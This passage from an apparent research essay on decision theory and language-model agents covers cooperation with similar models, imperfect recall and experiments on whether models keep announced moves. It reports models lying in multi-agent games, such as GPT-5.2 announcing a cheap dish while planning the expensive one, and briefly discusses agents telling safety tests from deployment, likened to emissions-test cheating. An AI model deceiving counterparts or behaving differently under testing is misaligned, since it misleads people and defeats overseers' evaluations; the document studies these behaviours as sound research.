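When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity, but they cooperated more as the score rose and reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Kimi K2.6, the model that other researchers trained towards defection, was one of the six.

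The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of runs when the score was 80 per cent, but in none when it was 100 per cent. GPT-4o cooperated in some runs and defected in others at every score.

Kundu and colleagues explain the general pattern by supposing that an agent considering a change of strategy assumes the other player will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise stay put. Suppose both players are defecting in the game with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0. Switching to cooperation is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1, compared with 0 for continuing to defect, so switching is better when b is above one half. An agent reasons as in a Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and chooses the best policy for both players to share when b is 1. The models'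 written reasoning fits this pattern, since they usually presented cooperation as the way to get the most for themselves and seldom appealed to the players' joint welfare.

The rule does not explain all of their behaviour. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three models cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. A model that chose the best policy for itself and its real copies would also need to check that the other player was one of them.

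## Does forgetting alone make an agent inconsistent?

An agent has no reason to abandon its best plan if it remembers everything, keeps the same goals and faces nobody who predicts its actions. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) treats this as a well-known result and shows that it can fail once the agent forgets. Language-model calls often lack a record of earlier calls, so a language-model agent could have reason to abandon its best plan even if its goals are steady and nobody predicts its actions.

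### An agent that forgets nothing

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree, like Hammond's, and group the decision points that the agent cannot tell apart into information sets. A plan must specify the same action, or the same probabilities of actions, at every point in a set. The agent has perfect recall if all the points in each set share the same history of earlier information sets and actions, so it can always work out what it has seen and done. Otherwise, it has imperfect recall.

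To see why the best plan survives under perfect recall, take any information set X that the plan reaches, and split the plan's expected value into two parts:

value of plan = contribution of paths that miss X + P(X) × value from X onwards

Suppose the agent reaches X and finds a better way to continue than its original plan. Under perfect recall, every information set it can reach from X contains only points beyond X. It could therefore have included the new continuation in its plan at the start without changing what it does on paths that miss X. If the agent has a 0.2 probability of reaching X and the new continuation is worth 10 points more, the amended plan is worth 2 points more at the start, so the original plan wasn't the best one.

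The argument needs all three assumptions. Stable preferences ensure that the agent values the 10 points equally at X and at the start. Without a predictor, changing the plan at X does not affect the payoffs on other paths. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the payoff after heads depends on the agent's answer after tails. Perfect recall lets the agent change what it does beyond X without changing what it does elsewhere.

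An agent with its whole transcript in context has close to perfect recall, because each context contains the previous one plus the latest output and results. If the weights encode the best plan for this kind of task, the agent has no reason to depart from it in later calls and would gain nothing from precommitment. It might still depart from the plan by sampling an unlikely token, and if the original plan was poor, revising it may be right.

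A model can also have the text and still, in effect, not remember it. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that imperfect recall can come from a failure of inference. For example, a driver may picture every junction perfectly and still not work out that this is the seventeenth. A model that overlooks a line in a long transcript fails in much the same way.

### Forgetting what an earlier call saw

The proof fails under imperfect recall because a later information set can also lie on paths that don't pass through X. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the agent learns something and then forgets it, and a small order-handling agent can have the same structure. Its first call receives the customer's colour choice, which is equally likely to be red or blue. It can refer the order to a human, which earns 2 points for red and 1 for blue, or pass it to a second call whose context omits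 the colour. The second call ships one colour, which earns 3 points if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The best plan is for the first call to refer red orders and pass on blue ones, and for the second call to ship blue. This averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 points. But once the first call has identified an order as red, it would score better by passing the order on and having the second call ship red, for 3 points. The original plan could not include this, because the second call would then have shipped red to the blue customers too.

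Battigalli (1997) doubted that this threatens the plan. Someone at one decision point cannot change what they will do at a later one unless some sign of the change gets through. If the first call passes on a red order, the second call will ship blue as planned and earn nothing, so the first call does best to refer the order after all. Piccione and Rubinstein answered, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), that an agent may be able to send an order even when it can't send the reasons for it. An officer watching a battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to signal when to fire. Similarly, the note "ship red" would be enough to raise the average to 3 points.

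### The absent-minded driver

In the example that made Piccione and Rubinstein's paper famous, the agent can't remember even whether he has already acted. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at each he won't remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, which means that a single path goes through the same information set more than once.

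If he has to do the same thing at every exit, he can't get home. A plan to exit takes him off at the first exit for 0, so he should plan to keep going for 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability q at each exit, the plan is worth

4 × q(1 − q) + 1 × q² = 4q − 3q²

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. Under this plan he always comes to the first exit and comes to the second on two trips in three, so in the long run three out of every five exits he faces are first exits. He therefore gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Holding that belief fixed, he reconsiders q for the rest of the trip:

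3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

The best value is now q = 1/3. He calculates that switching raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who always reasons this way will continue with probability 1/3 at both exits, and will average only 4/3 − 3/9 = 1.

His tastes have not changed, and Battigalli notes that this separates the case from Strotz's. He has also learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. Further thought doesn't return him to his plan. If he expects to continue with probability 1/3, he should assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and the best q becomes 1/2. Repeating the calculation brings him to q = 4/9, the only plan that passes Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, with an expected payoff of about 1.19.

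The calculation lets the driver's present and future choices vary but holds his past choice fixed. The belief of 3/5 is based on his having continued with probability 2/3 at any earlier exit, while the new q applies from now on. A commenter on a post by Wei Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, tried letting the belief change with q. The expected payoff at an exit is then (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q), which is highest at about 0.53. The commenter explained that this is still the wrong quantity to maximise, because it double-counts trips that reach both exits, although each trip yields only one payoff.

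### Deciding only at the present exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver considers different things in the bar and on the road but deny any inconsistency. A driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He will reason the same way at the other exit, but he isn't there now, so he should take his behaviour there as given.

Suppose he takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is now at the first exit and continues, he will reach the second and can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. His options are therefore worth:

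Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continuing and exiting tie, so he has no reason to change the probabilities he chose in the bar. In general, continuing is worth (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) more than exiting, so he would want to continue if q were below 2/3 and to exit if it were above. The plan he made in the bar is therefore the only one that is stable on the road.

Piccione and Rubinstein had worked through the same arithmetic in their original paper, but they did not think it was the only reasonable way to analyze the problem. They asked why the driver should treat a change of mind at one exit as a one-off that tells him nothing about what he will do at the other, where the circumstances are identical. They also imagined a driver who can replace his decision rule with one that runs automatically from then on. This driver does control what happens later, so the comparison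 between 1.8 and 1.6 applies to him again. An agent that can edit its own standing instructions has a similar power, although if it finds the edit on a later call, it can infer that the call isn't the first.

The reply also depends on the driver being able to randomise. Suppose he can't, like a language model at temperature zero, and follows the best available plan, which is never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting just this once is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 1. So he will want to break the plan even if he controls only the present exit, and no other plan is stable either. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest in this case.

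Wei Dai asked why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it. This is the updateless answer, and it works with or without randomising. It doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit. Wei Dai conceded that this was not very satisfying, since that probability seems like it should matter.

An agent's beliefs can also change during a trip without making its plan inconsistent. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the road at each of two identical exits with probability 1/2. Before the trip, the chance that the car passes both exits is 1/4, but at an exit the passenger should put it at 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an exit. The passenger can still work out in advance that buying at every exit is worth $5 per trip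 on average, because every winning trip includes two ticket purchases. Similarly, a model that estimates on every call whether its run will be long should give a higher probability than a forecaster who answers once per run, because long runs contain more calls.

### Two calls with one context

A language-model agent can face exactly the driver's problem. Suppose software starts a fresh call on each of two nights, and each time the agent must choose whether to publish a report or wait. The prompt is the same both nights and contains no date or record of the night before. Publishing is worth 0 on the first night, when the data are incomplete, and 4 on the second. If the agent waits both times, an editor releases an old version, worth 1.

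The two calls belong to one information set because the weights, the context and the sampling settings fix the probability of each output, and all three are the same on both nights. So no policy can make publishing more likely on the second night than on the first. The software still draws the two outputs separately, so the agent can wait on one night and publish on the next. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) represents the driver as one decision rule with two independent draws. The paper calls an agent forgetful if, like the order-handling agent, it has lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier choice, and absent-minded if it can't tell whether it has already chosen.

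Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation that suits these calls better than the picture of a man with a bad memory. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell described the decision maker as an organisation whose members have the same interests, act at different times and cannot talk to each other. Each member follows instructions from the centre, and the instructions together make up the strategy. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They suggest treating many instances of the same agent, started by different users in different settings, as one agent that forgets.

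### Calls that take each other as given

Aumann and colleagues' reply extends to larger problems. In the multiselves approach, the agent chooses its action at each information set as if it had no influence over what it does at the others. A plan is a multiselves equilibrium if the agent can't do better by changing its action at any one information set while keeping the rest of the plan fixed. When one path can pass through the same information set several times, the theorist must also decide whether changing the action on one visit changes it on the others.

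Under causal decision theory, the agent assumes that it changes its action only on this visit and follows the plan on all others, as in Aumann and colleagues' calculation. Under evidential decision theory, an agent that changes its action now should expect to make the same change on every other visit to the same information set, past and future. The driver therefore chooses the q that maximizes 4q − 3q², which is again 2/3.

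Each theory needs its own way of assigning beliefs. The driver's 3/5 comes from counting visits, a method philosophers call thirding after a related puzzle. Halving instead fixes the probability of each trip first and then divides it among the exits on that trip. With q = 2/3, this gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so a causal driver who halves will abandon the best plan.

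Halving can also cost money. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent makes one stop or two. At each stop, someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one stop and loses $1 otherwise. A halver thinks the chances are even, so it accepts every time and loses an average of 45 cents per trip. An evidential halver avoids this loss because it expects that if it accepts now, it will accept at every stop.

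Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that, with these pairings, every plan that is best at the start is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the causal version to games with several players and proved that at least one equilibrium always exists. So if the agent can randomise and each call expects the others to follow the best plan, no call can gain by departing from it. In this sense, forgetting alone doesn't force an agent to be inconsistent.

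But bad plans can be equilibria too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be restated with two calls. One writes a file in an old or a new format, and the other chooses which format to read, with no record of the first choice. The agent scores 2 points if both calls use the new format, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. If one call uses the old format, the agent scores more when the other does too, so using the old format in both is an equilibrium. It would still be one if the new format were worth 1,000 points or more, so there is no limit to how much worse than the best plan an equilibrium can be.

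Evidential reasoning doesn't help with the file formats, because the writing and reading calls have different contexts and the formal definition lets an agent treat its choice as evidence only about calls with the same context. It does help when the contexts match. Tewolde and colleagues describe a highway with identical exits, where a driver earns 6 if he continues twice and then exits, and nothing otherwise. If he continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c). A driver who always exits gets nothing, yet on the causal view he can't improve by continuing once, because he will still leave at the next exit. On the evidential view, his choice at one exit is evidence that he chooses the same way at the others, so switching to even odds is worth 6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.75. The best plan, c = 2/3, is worth about 0.89.

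Causal equilibria also matter for models trained with rewards. Tewolde and colleagues proved that these equilibria are the points where small changes to the plan bring no first-order improvement. In the two-exit problem, the slope of 4q − 3q² is 4 − 6q, the same expression that decided whether continuing was better than exiting. A learner that follows the slope of the average reward for the whole task can therefore find causal equilibria, but it can also stop at a bad one. On the longer highway, the slope is zero at c = 0, so a learner that starts there will stay there.

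### When a call may be a trial run

Imperfect recall can give an agent a causal reason to keep a promise. Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker tests a copy of the model on the town call, using exactly the same text as the real call. The model always pays, so half the calls that receive this text are trials and half are real. Paying in a trial causes a rescue worth $999,900, net of the $100 the traveller later pays. Paying in the real call loses $100. On average, paying is better by (999,900 − 100)/2 = $499,900, so causal decision theory recommends it.

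This strategy works only if the agent cares about what happens to the real traveller even in a call that turns out to be a trial, and if nothing in the context reveals which calls are trials. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far the strategy works under different theories of what an agent should believe about where it is. In general, there may be several ratifiable policies or none, where "ratifiable" has much the same sense as it does for Bell and colleagues' learners.

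If the agent could tell that the town call was real, it would no longer have a causal reason to pay, and a driver who foresaw this would leave the traveller in the desert. Better memory can therefore make an agent worse off when others act on predictions of its behaviour. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures this effect by dividing a player's payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. In some two-player games, restoring one player's recall reduces both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were.

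Safety testers depend on the same kind of ignorance. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulated tests of an AI agent are informative only if the agent can't tell simulation from deployment, and that the agent must therefore forget whether it has already acted in a simulation. The paper compares an agent that can tell the difference to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests.

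### The cost of finding the best plan

Working out the best plan and following it is easy when there are only two exits. With perfect recall, this stays manageable in large problems because the agent can solve the last decisions first and work backwards. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that the time this takes grows only as a polynomial in the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, the right action at one information set can depend on the choices at all the others, and thirty information sets with two actions each allow about a billion deterministic plans.

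Deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Tewolde and colleagues showed that this holds even if the agent is never absent-minded, has two actions at each information set and faces a tree only four steps deep. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, then for any fixed margin below 1/8, it is still NP-hard to distinguish a problem in which some plan reaches a target from one in which every plan falls short by at least that margin.

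Causal equilibria are easier to find. A computer can find an approximate one in polynomial time if the required precision is moderate. At much finer precision, the problem is as hard as a broad class of local search problems that have no known fast general method. Approximate evidential equilibria are harder to find unless the number of actions at each information set is limited.

In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks for these problems, with 61 cases that include simulated tests and tasks in which an agent must forget private data. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished only on tiny cases. Methods that look only for causal equilibria handled much larger cases. The fastest were regret-matching algorithms, which choose each action in proportion to how much better it would have done so far. They were often orders of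 magnitude faster than gradient descent, and their plans were at least as good.

These results are a reason not to expect each call to work out the best overall plan for itself, although they concern worst cases and standard test problems, and many real agents face simpler ones. Each call would have to consider every context that other calls might receive, and if two calls chose different plans, their actions might be incompatible. A developer or operator can avoid this mismatch by computing a plan once and putting it into the weights or into every context. In the file-format example, the shared line "use the new format" is enough.

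### Clues that tell calls apart

Real calls seldom match the driver's situation exactly. Many systems put the date and time into the context, and files or web pages may have changed since the last call. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately ruled out memory aids, but most agents have some. Even a small clue can change the best plan for the agent that publishes the report:

| What the agent has | Best plan | Average |
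| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical contexts, temperature zero | Always wait | 1 |
| Identical contexts, random sampling | Publish with probability 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Labels A and B in random order | A publishes, B waits | 2 |
| The date, or a note from the first night | Wait, then publish | 4 |

The labels work even though neither call has information about which night it is. If B comes first, it waits and A publishes on the right night, scoring 4 points. If A comes first, it publishes too early and scores 0. This plan comes from the economist Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, where he argues that theorists should always formulate such problems so that no path meets the same information set twice. The driver then becomes two agents with equal chances of acting first. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this lets the two agents behave differently and average 2 points,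 which no single driver could achieve. Their objection is reasonable for a person at two identical exits, but software can easily give two calls different labels.

A clue helps only if it changes what the model does. A model that has the date in its context but publishes with the same probability on both nights does no better than one without the date. Some calls also receive identical text. If a call makes a payment but a network fault hides the result, the software may send the same text again, and nothing in that text shows whether the customer has already paid.

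## Do models keep to promises and choices they have made?

To test how well a model keeps its word, an experimenter has to include the earlier promise or choice in the later call's context and leave the model free to follow it or not. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this, and in one, models broke more than half of their supposed promises. But an agent may break a promise without changing its mind, either because it never meant to keep it or because the software happened to sample an unlikely output.

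### Promises the models did not write

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on six games for three to five players. In each prompt, they gave the model the rules, its own publicly announced move and the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual move. Averaged over models and games, the move differed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

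Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements rather than letting the models write them, so that every model would face the same situations. The announcements were cheap talk, and the prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise its payout. Even Gauthier, who thought an agent should keep a promise that had left it better off, would see little reason for the model to keep to its announcement, because nobody had given it anything in return.

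The 56.6 per cent compares with an overall rate of 66.7 per cent for a model that ignores its own announcements. The scenarios combined every announcement the model could have made with each pattern of announcements by the others, so such a model would match its announcement only by chance. It would break 50 per cent of its announcements in the three games with two possible moves and 83 per cent in the three games with six.

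GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7 per cent of its supposed announcements, with 50 per cent in every two-move game and 83 per cent in every six-move game. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close, at 63.9 and 68.2 per cent. The average for all nine models is ten points below the benchmark, so the announcements had some effect on their choices. The effect was largest for Qwen3-30B, which broke only 29.4 per cent. In one game, players decide how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pool. A player always gets a higher score by contributing nothing, but Qwen3-30B always contributed the amount it had supposedly announced.

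In a two-move game, announcing one move rather than the other changes the probability of playing it by an average of 1 − 2b, where b is the rate of broken announcements. The effect is zero when b is 50 per cent and negative when b is higher. In another game, players choose whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. With three players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did the opposite of what it had announced, whether that was going or staying at home. Half of these reversals would have left it worse off if the others had done as they announced, so payoff-seeking is not an obvious explanation.

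Some broken promises helped everyone. Suppose a model and two other players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten fish, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives, but this counts as a lie under the study's definition. Models broke their announcements 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

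Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model did not do what it had announced. The reasoning never mentioned the announcement in about half of these cases, ranging from 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini. In another 4 per cent, it mentioned the announcement but did not acknowledge departing from it. A missing mention is weak evidence that a model ignored its announcement, since the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some developers filter the reasoning their models show. But GPT-5-mini's moves are also consistent with ignoring its announcements.

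Chance also affected the models' moves. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted the most common move as the model's decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same move all five times in 93 per cent of scenarios, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22 per cent. In one response, Qwen3-30B reasoned that catching more fish than announced would break its promise and concluded that zero was the best catch, but its recorded move was five fish.

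### Planned lies and changes of mind

Telling a lie from a change of mind requires knowing what the agent intended before it made its promise. In a second experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent privately wrote down the move it intended to make, wrote its own announcement of a move to the others, read their announcements and made its final choice. The prompt for the final choice repeated both the agent's private plan and its announcement, so the agent could not have forgotten either.

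The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke just under half of the promises they announced. About 79 per cent of these broken promises were lies from the start, because the announcement already differed from the agent's private plan.

In the games with two moves, we can also work out from the published figures how often agents departed from their private plans. An agent can do this by announcing the move it planned and then playing the other, or by announcing the other move and then playing that move.

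| Game | Model | Announcements broken | Private plans not followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a restaurant bill | GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 0.5% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Visiting the bar | GPT-5.2 | 49.3% | 38.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Finding a volunteer | GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 46.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 35.6% |
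| | Llama 4 Maverick | 65.7% | 9.5% |

In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, but the diner pays only $1.20 of that. Each diner therefore always does better by ordering the expensive dish, although all five do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 usually planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one, and then ordered the expensive one. This was dishonest, but GPT-5.2 was dynamically consistent in the sense of carrying out its original plan, which it did in 99.9 per cent of rounds.

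Departures from the plan were much more common in the volunteer game. If at least one player volunteers, the volunteers get nothing and the rest get $1 each. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. GPT-5.2 departed from its plan in 46.3 per cent of rounds. In 27.9 per cent of rounds it announced its planned move and then switched, and in 18.4 per cent it planned to break its announcement but then kept it.

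These switches are not necessarily inconsistent, because the agents had new information by the time they chose. An agent that planned to volunteer has good reason to change its move when it reads that someone else will volunteer. The planning prompt included a question about how the agent would react to the others' announcements, so the switch may have been part of the plan. Shi and colleagues compared the final move only with the intended move, so their categories do not distinguish a planned reaction from a change of mind. They also caution that the written plans may not reflect the computation that produced the final moves.

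### When models read announcements differently

In some games, the agents' announcements became more accurate over the ten rounds. After each round, every agent saw what the others had announced and done, and rated how far it trusted each of them. The software added these ratings to that agent's next planning prompt, which gave agents the kind of record that reputations depend on.

But an agent can make its announcements accurate by changing what it announces. In the restaurant game with one Claude agent and four GPT agents, both models broke about 90 per cent of their announcements in the first round and none by the fourth. They ordered the expensive dish throughout but began to announce it. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while each agent continued to earn $2 a round.

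Two models came to make mostly honest announcements in the token game, but in different ways that a count of broken promises alone would miss. In groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2 agents, broken announcements fell from 97 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last. In all-Claude groups they fell from 100 to 8 per cent. The average payoffs imply that by the last round the GPT agents were contributing almost nothing, whereas the Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens each.

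Llama did badly in the restaurant game with other models. A single Llama agent that announced first earned an average of $0.82 a round among four GPT agents, who earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. It lost more when it announced last, after reading everyone else's message. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments to coordinate around, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

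That may be right, but some of their other results are hard to reconcile with it. In all-Llama groups, the agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them $2.99 a round. An agent that believed the others' announcements would have expected four expensive orders. Shi and colleagues also found that when Llama announced first in a group with four Claude agents, Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55 per cent of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcement 80 per cent of the time. If Llama were the one following announcements, we would expect its rate to be the higher of the two.

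A match can also be a coincidence, because an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match everyone who announces it. In a better test, the researchers would set the other players' announcements, as they did in the one-shot experiment, and vary them to see whether Llama's orders changed. If the orders stayed the same, Llama's losses in mixed groups would be due to a habit of ordering the cheap dish and would have little to do with trust.

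### How a visible answer holds a model

The game experiments always showed the model its announcement, so they can't be used to measure how much difference seeing it made. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that can, although it used answers to factual questions rather than promises.

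A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, the researchers asked for a final answer and told the model that it could change its mind. Half the time, they replaced the first answer in the transcript with "xx". They also included advice from a fictitious second model, presented as real, and gave its accuracy as between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out.

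| Model and advice | Changed answer when first answer was hidden | Changed answer when it was shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrary advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, advice blanked out | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, contrary advice | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview, all advice | 42.6% | 18.1% |

When GPT-4o received no advice and could not see its first answer, it gave a different answer more than a third of the time, even though it had learned nothing new about the city. Kumaran and colleagues attribute such changes to random sampling and small differences between the two prompts. When GPT-4o could see its first answer, again without advice, it almost never changed it. Gemma never changed a first answer it could see without contrary advice.

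The model was still using the question, rather than simply copying the visible answer. The researchers tested this with a very easy task, in which the model had to say which of two numbers was even. They sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own correct answer.

Another possible explanation was that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes into the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The effect remained. Models changed 33.2 per cent of their answers when the first answer was hidden and 17.2 per cent when it was shown.

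Gemma gave extra weight to an answer because the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3 per cent of cases when the answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was shown. Gemma's behaviour departs from Hedden's account of rationality, on which an agent should treat its own past opinions as it would treat anyone else's.

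A visible record therefore works as a weak commitment. Changing the answer carried no penalty, and the prompt explicitly allowed it, but the record still made a change less likely. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as a bias, because seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence without giving it any new evidence. The tendency is a fault in answering factual questions, but it could be useful in an agent that has promised to review someone's code. It may also help explain why agents in the repeated games kept so closely to their private plans in some conditions, since the final prompt repeated those plans to them.

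A recorded answer commits a model only weakly, though. The model loses nothing by sticking to an answer about latitude, whereas keeping an announcement in the games often meant giving up money. The record also did little to stop GPT-4o from changing its answer when an adviser disagreed.

Models gave contrary advice far too much weight. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy chooses the other option. The model's confidence should fall to

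(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With their first answers hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, and GPT-4o's 2.44 times. A fall 2.58 times as large would take the model in this example down to about 37 per cent, and it would switch. Supportive advice had almost exactly the effect it should have had, which suggests that the models were not simply deferring to whatever the adviser said.

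Advice no better than a coin toss could change Gemma's answer. When its first answer to a two-option question was hidden and an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent. An agent like this might keep to a recorded decision through many uneventful calls and then drop it at the first objection, even a poor one. Kumaran and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may differ in newer ones.

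### Waiting for twenty steps

A plan can also fail because the agent has to keep to it repeatedly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could claim one point and end the run, or wait. If it waited until the end, it received two points. The researchers did 84,540 runs with models from eight families. Most of the models were small or already old in 2026.

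The agents waited to the end in 82.4 per cent of runs. They claimed the point at the first step in 6.2 per cent, and later in the remaining 11.4 per cent.

Ordinary impatience can't explain the later claims. Suppose the agent discounts hyperbolically, so that two points at a delay of D steps are worth 2/(1 + kD) now. It should wait if that is more than 1, or equivalently if kD is less than 1. D shrinks with every step, so an agent patient enough to wait at the first step has even more reason to wait at the next. The same is true if it discounts at a constant rate. The agent in the earlier example switched because the $60 drew closer, but here the smaller reward is available immediately at every step.

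Small random errors could produce this many late claims. If an agent that waits at the first step has a 0.7 per cent chance of claiming at each of the other 19, about 12 per cent of such agents will fail to reach the end. But chance is not the whole explanation, because the failure rate varied greatly between models and prompts. The classified explanations for early claims included 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and only 15 from GPT-4o mini.

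The character that the prompt told the model to play had the strongest influence. Compared with playing an adult, playing a child multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65, and playing an elderly person multiplied them by 5.6. Multiplying the odds by 8.65 would raise a 0.7 per cent chance of claiming per step to about 5.7 per cent. A prompt can evidently make a model act as if it had different preferences. But each agent kept the same character for the whole run, so these results don't show that its preferences changed during the run.

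Extra deliberation did not help. In half of the conditions, the agent had to question itself before choosing, which slightly raised the odds of claiming, by a factor of 1.10. Bogdanov and colleagues also found that among agents that claimed early, those whose explanations used more words such as "because", "if" and "but" were more likely to contradict themselves. The rate of contradiction rose from 0.4 per cent in the quarter with the fewest such words to 1.9 per cent in the quarter with the most. This relationship is weak, and it does not show whether longer reasoning makes an agent claim early, because the comparison excludes agents that waited.

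The agents' explanations for giving in changed over time. Among those that gave in during the first few steps, 43 per cent wrote about craving or impulse. Among those that gave in during the last few, 16 per cent did, and explanations based on tiredness or on costs and benefits became more common. Models do not get tired from waiting, and Bogdanov and colleagues think the models had most likely learned how people write about self-control and reproduced the pattern.

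Commitments can fail faster when someone is trying to break them. The benchmark in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* has one agent narrate a story that must respect a fixed set of facts and commitments, while another agent acts as a player in it. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of 42 per cent after 20 turns, which a failure rate of just over 4 per cent per turn would produce. The narrator's commitments came from a specification, so, like the assigned announcements in the one-shot games, they were not promises the model had chosen to make.

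### Separating the possible causes

A model's later act may differ from its earlier promise or choice for at least four reasons, and each reason needs a different test.

| Cause | Best evidence so far | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic deviation | GPT-5.2 announced cheap dishes while privately planning to order expensive ones | Ask for a private plan before the promise, then vary the gain from breaking it |
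| Sampling noise | Qwen3-30B often gave different moves when rerun on the same scenario | Run the later call many times on identical text |
| Lost record | GPT-4o changed many more answers when it could not see its first one | Show the record in some runs and hide it in others |
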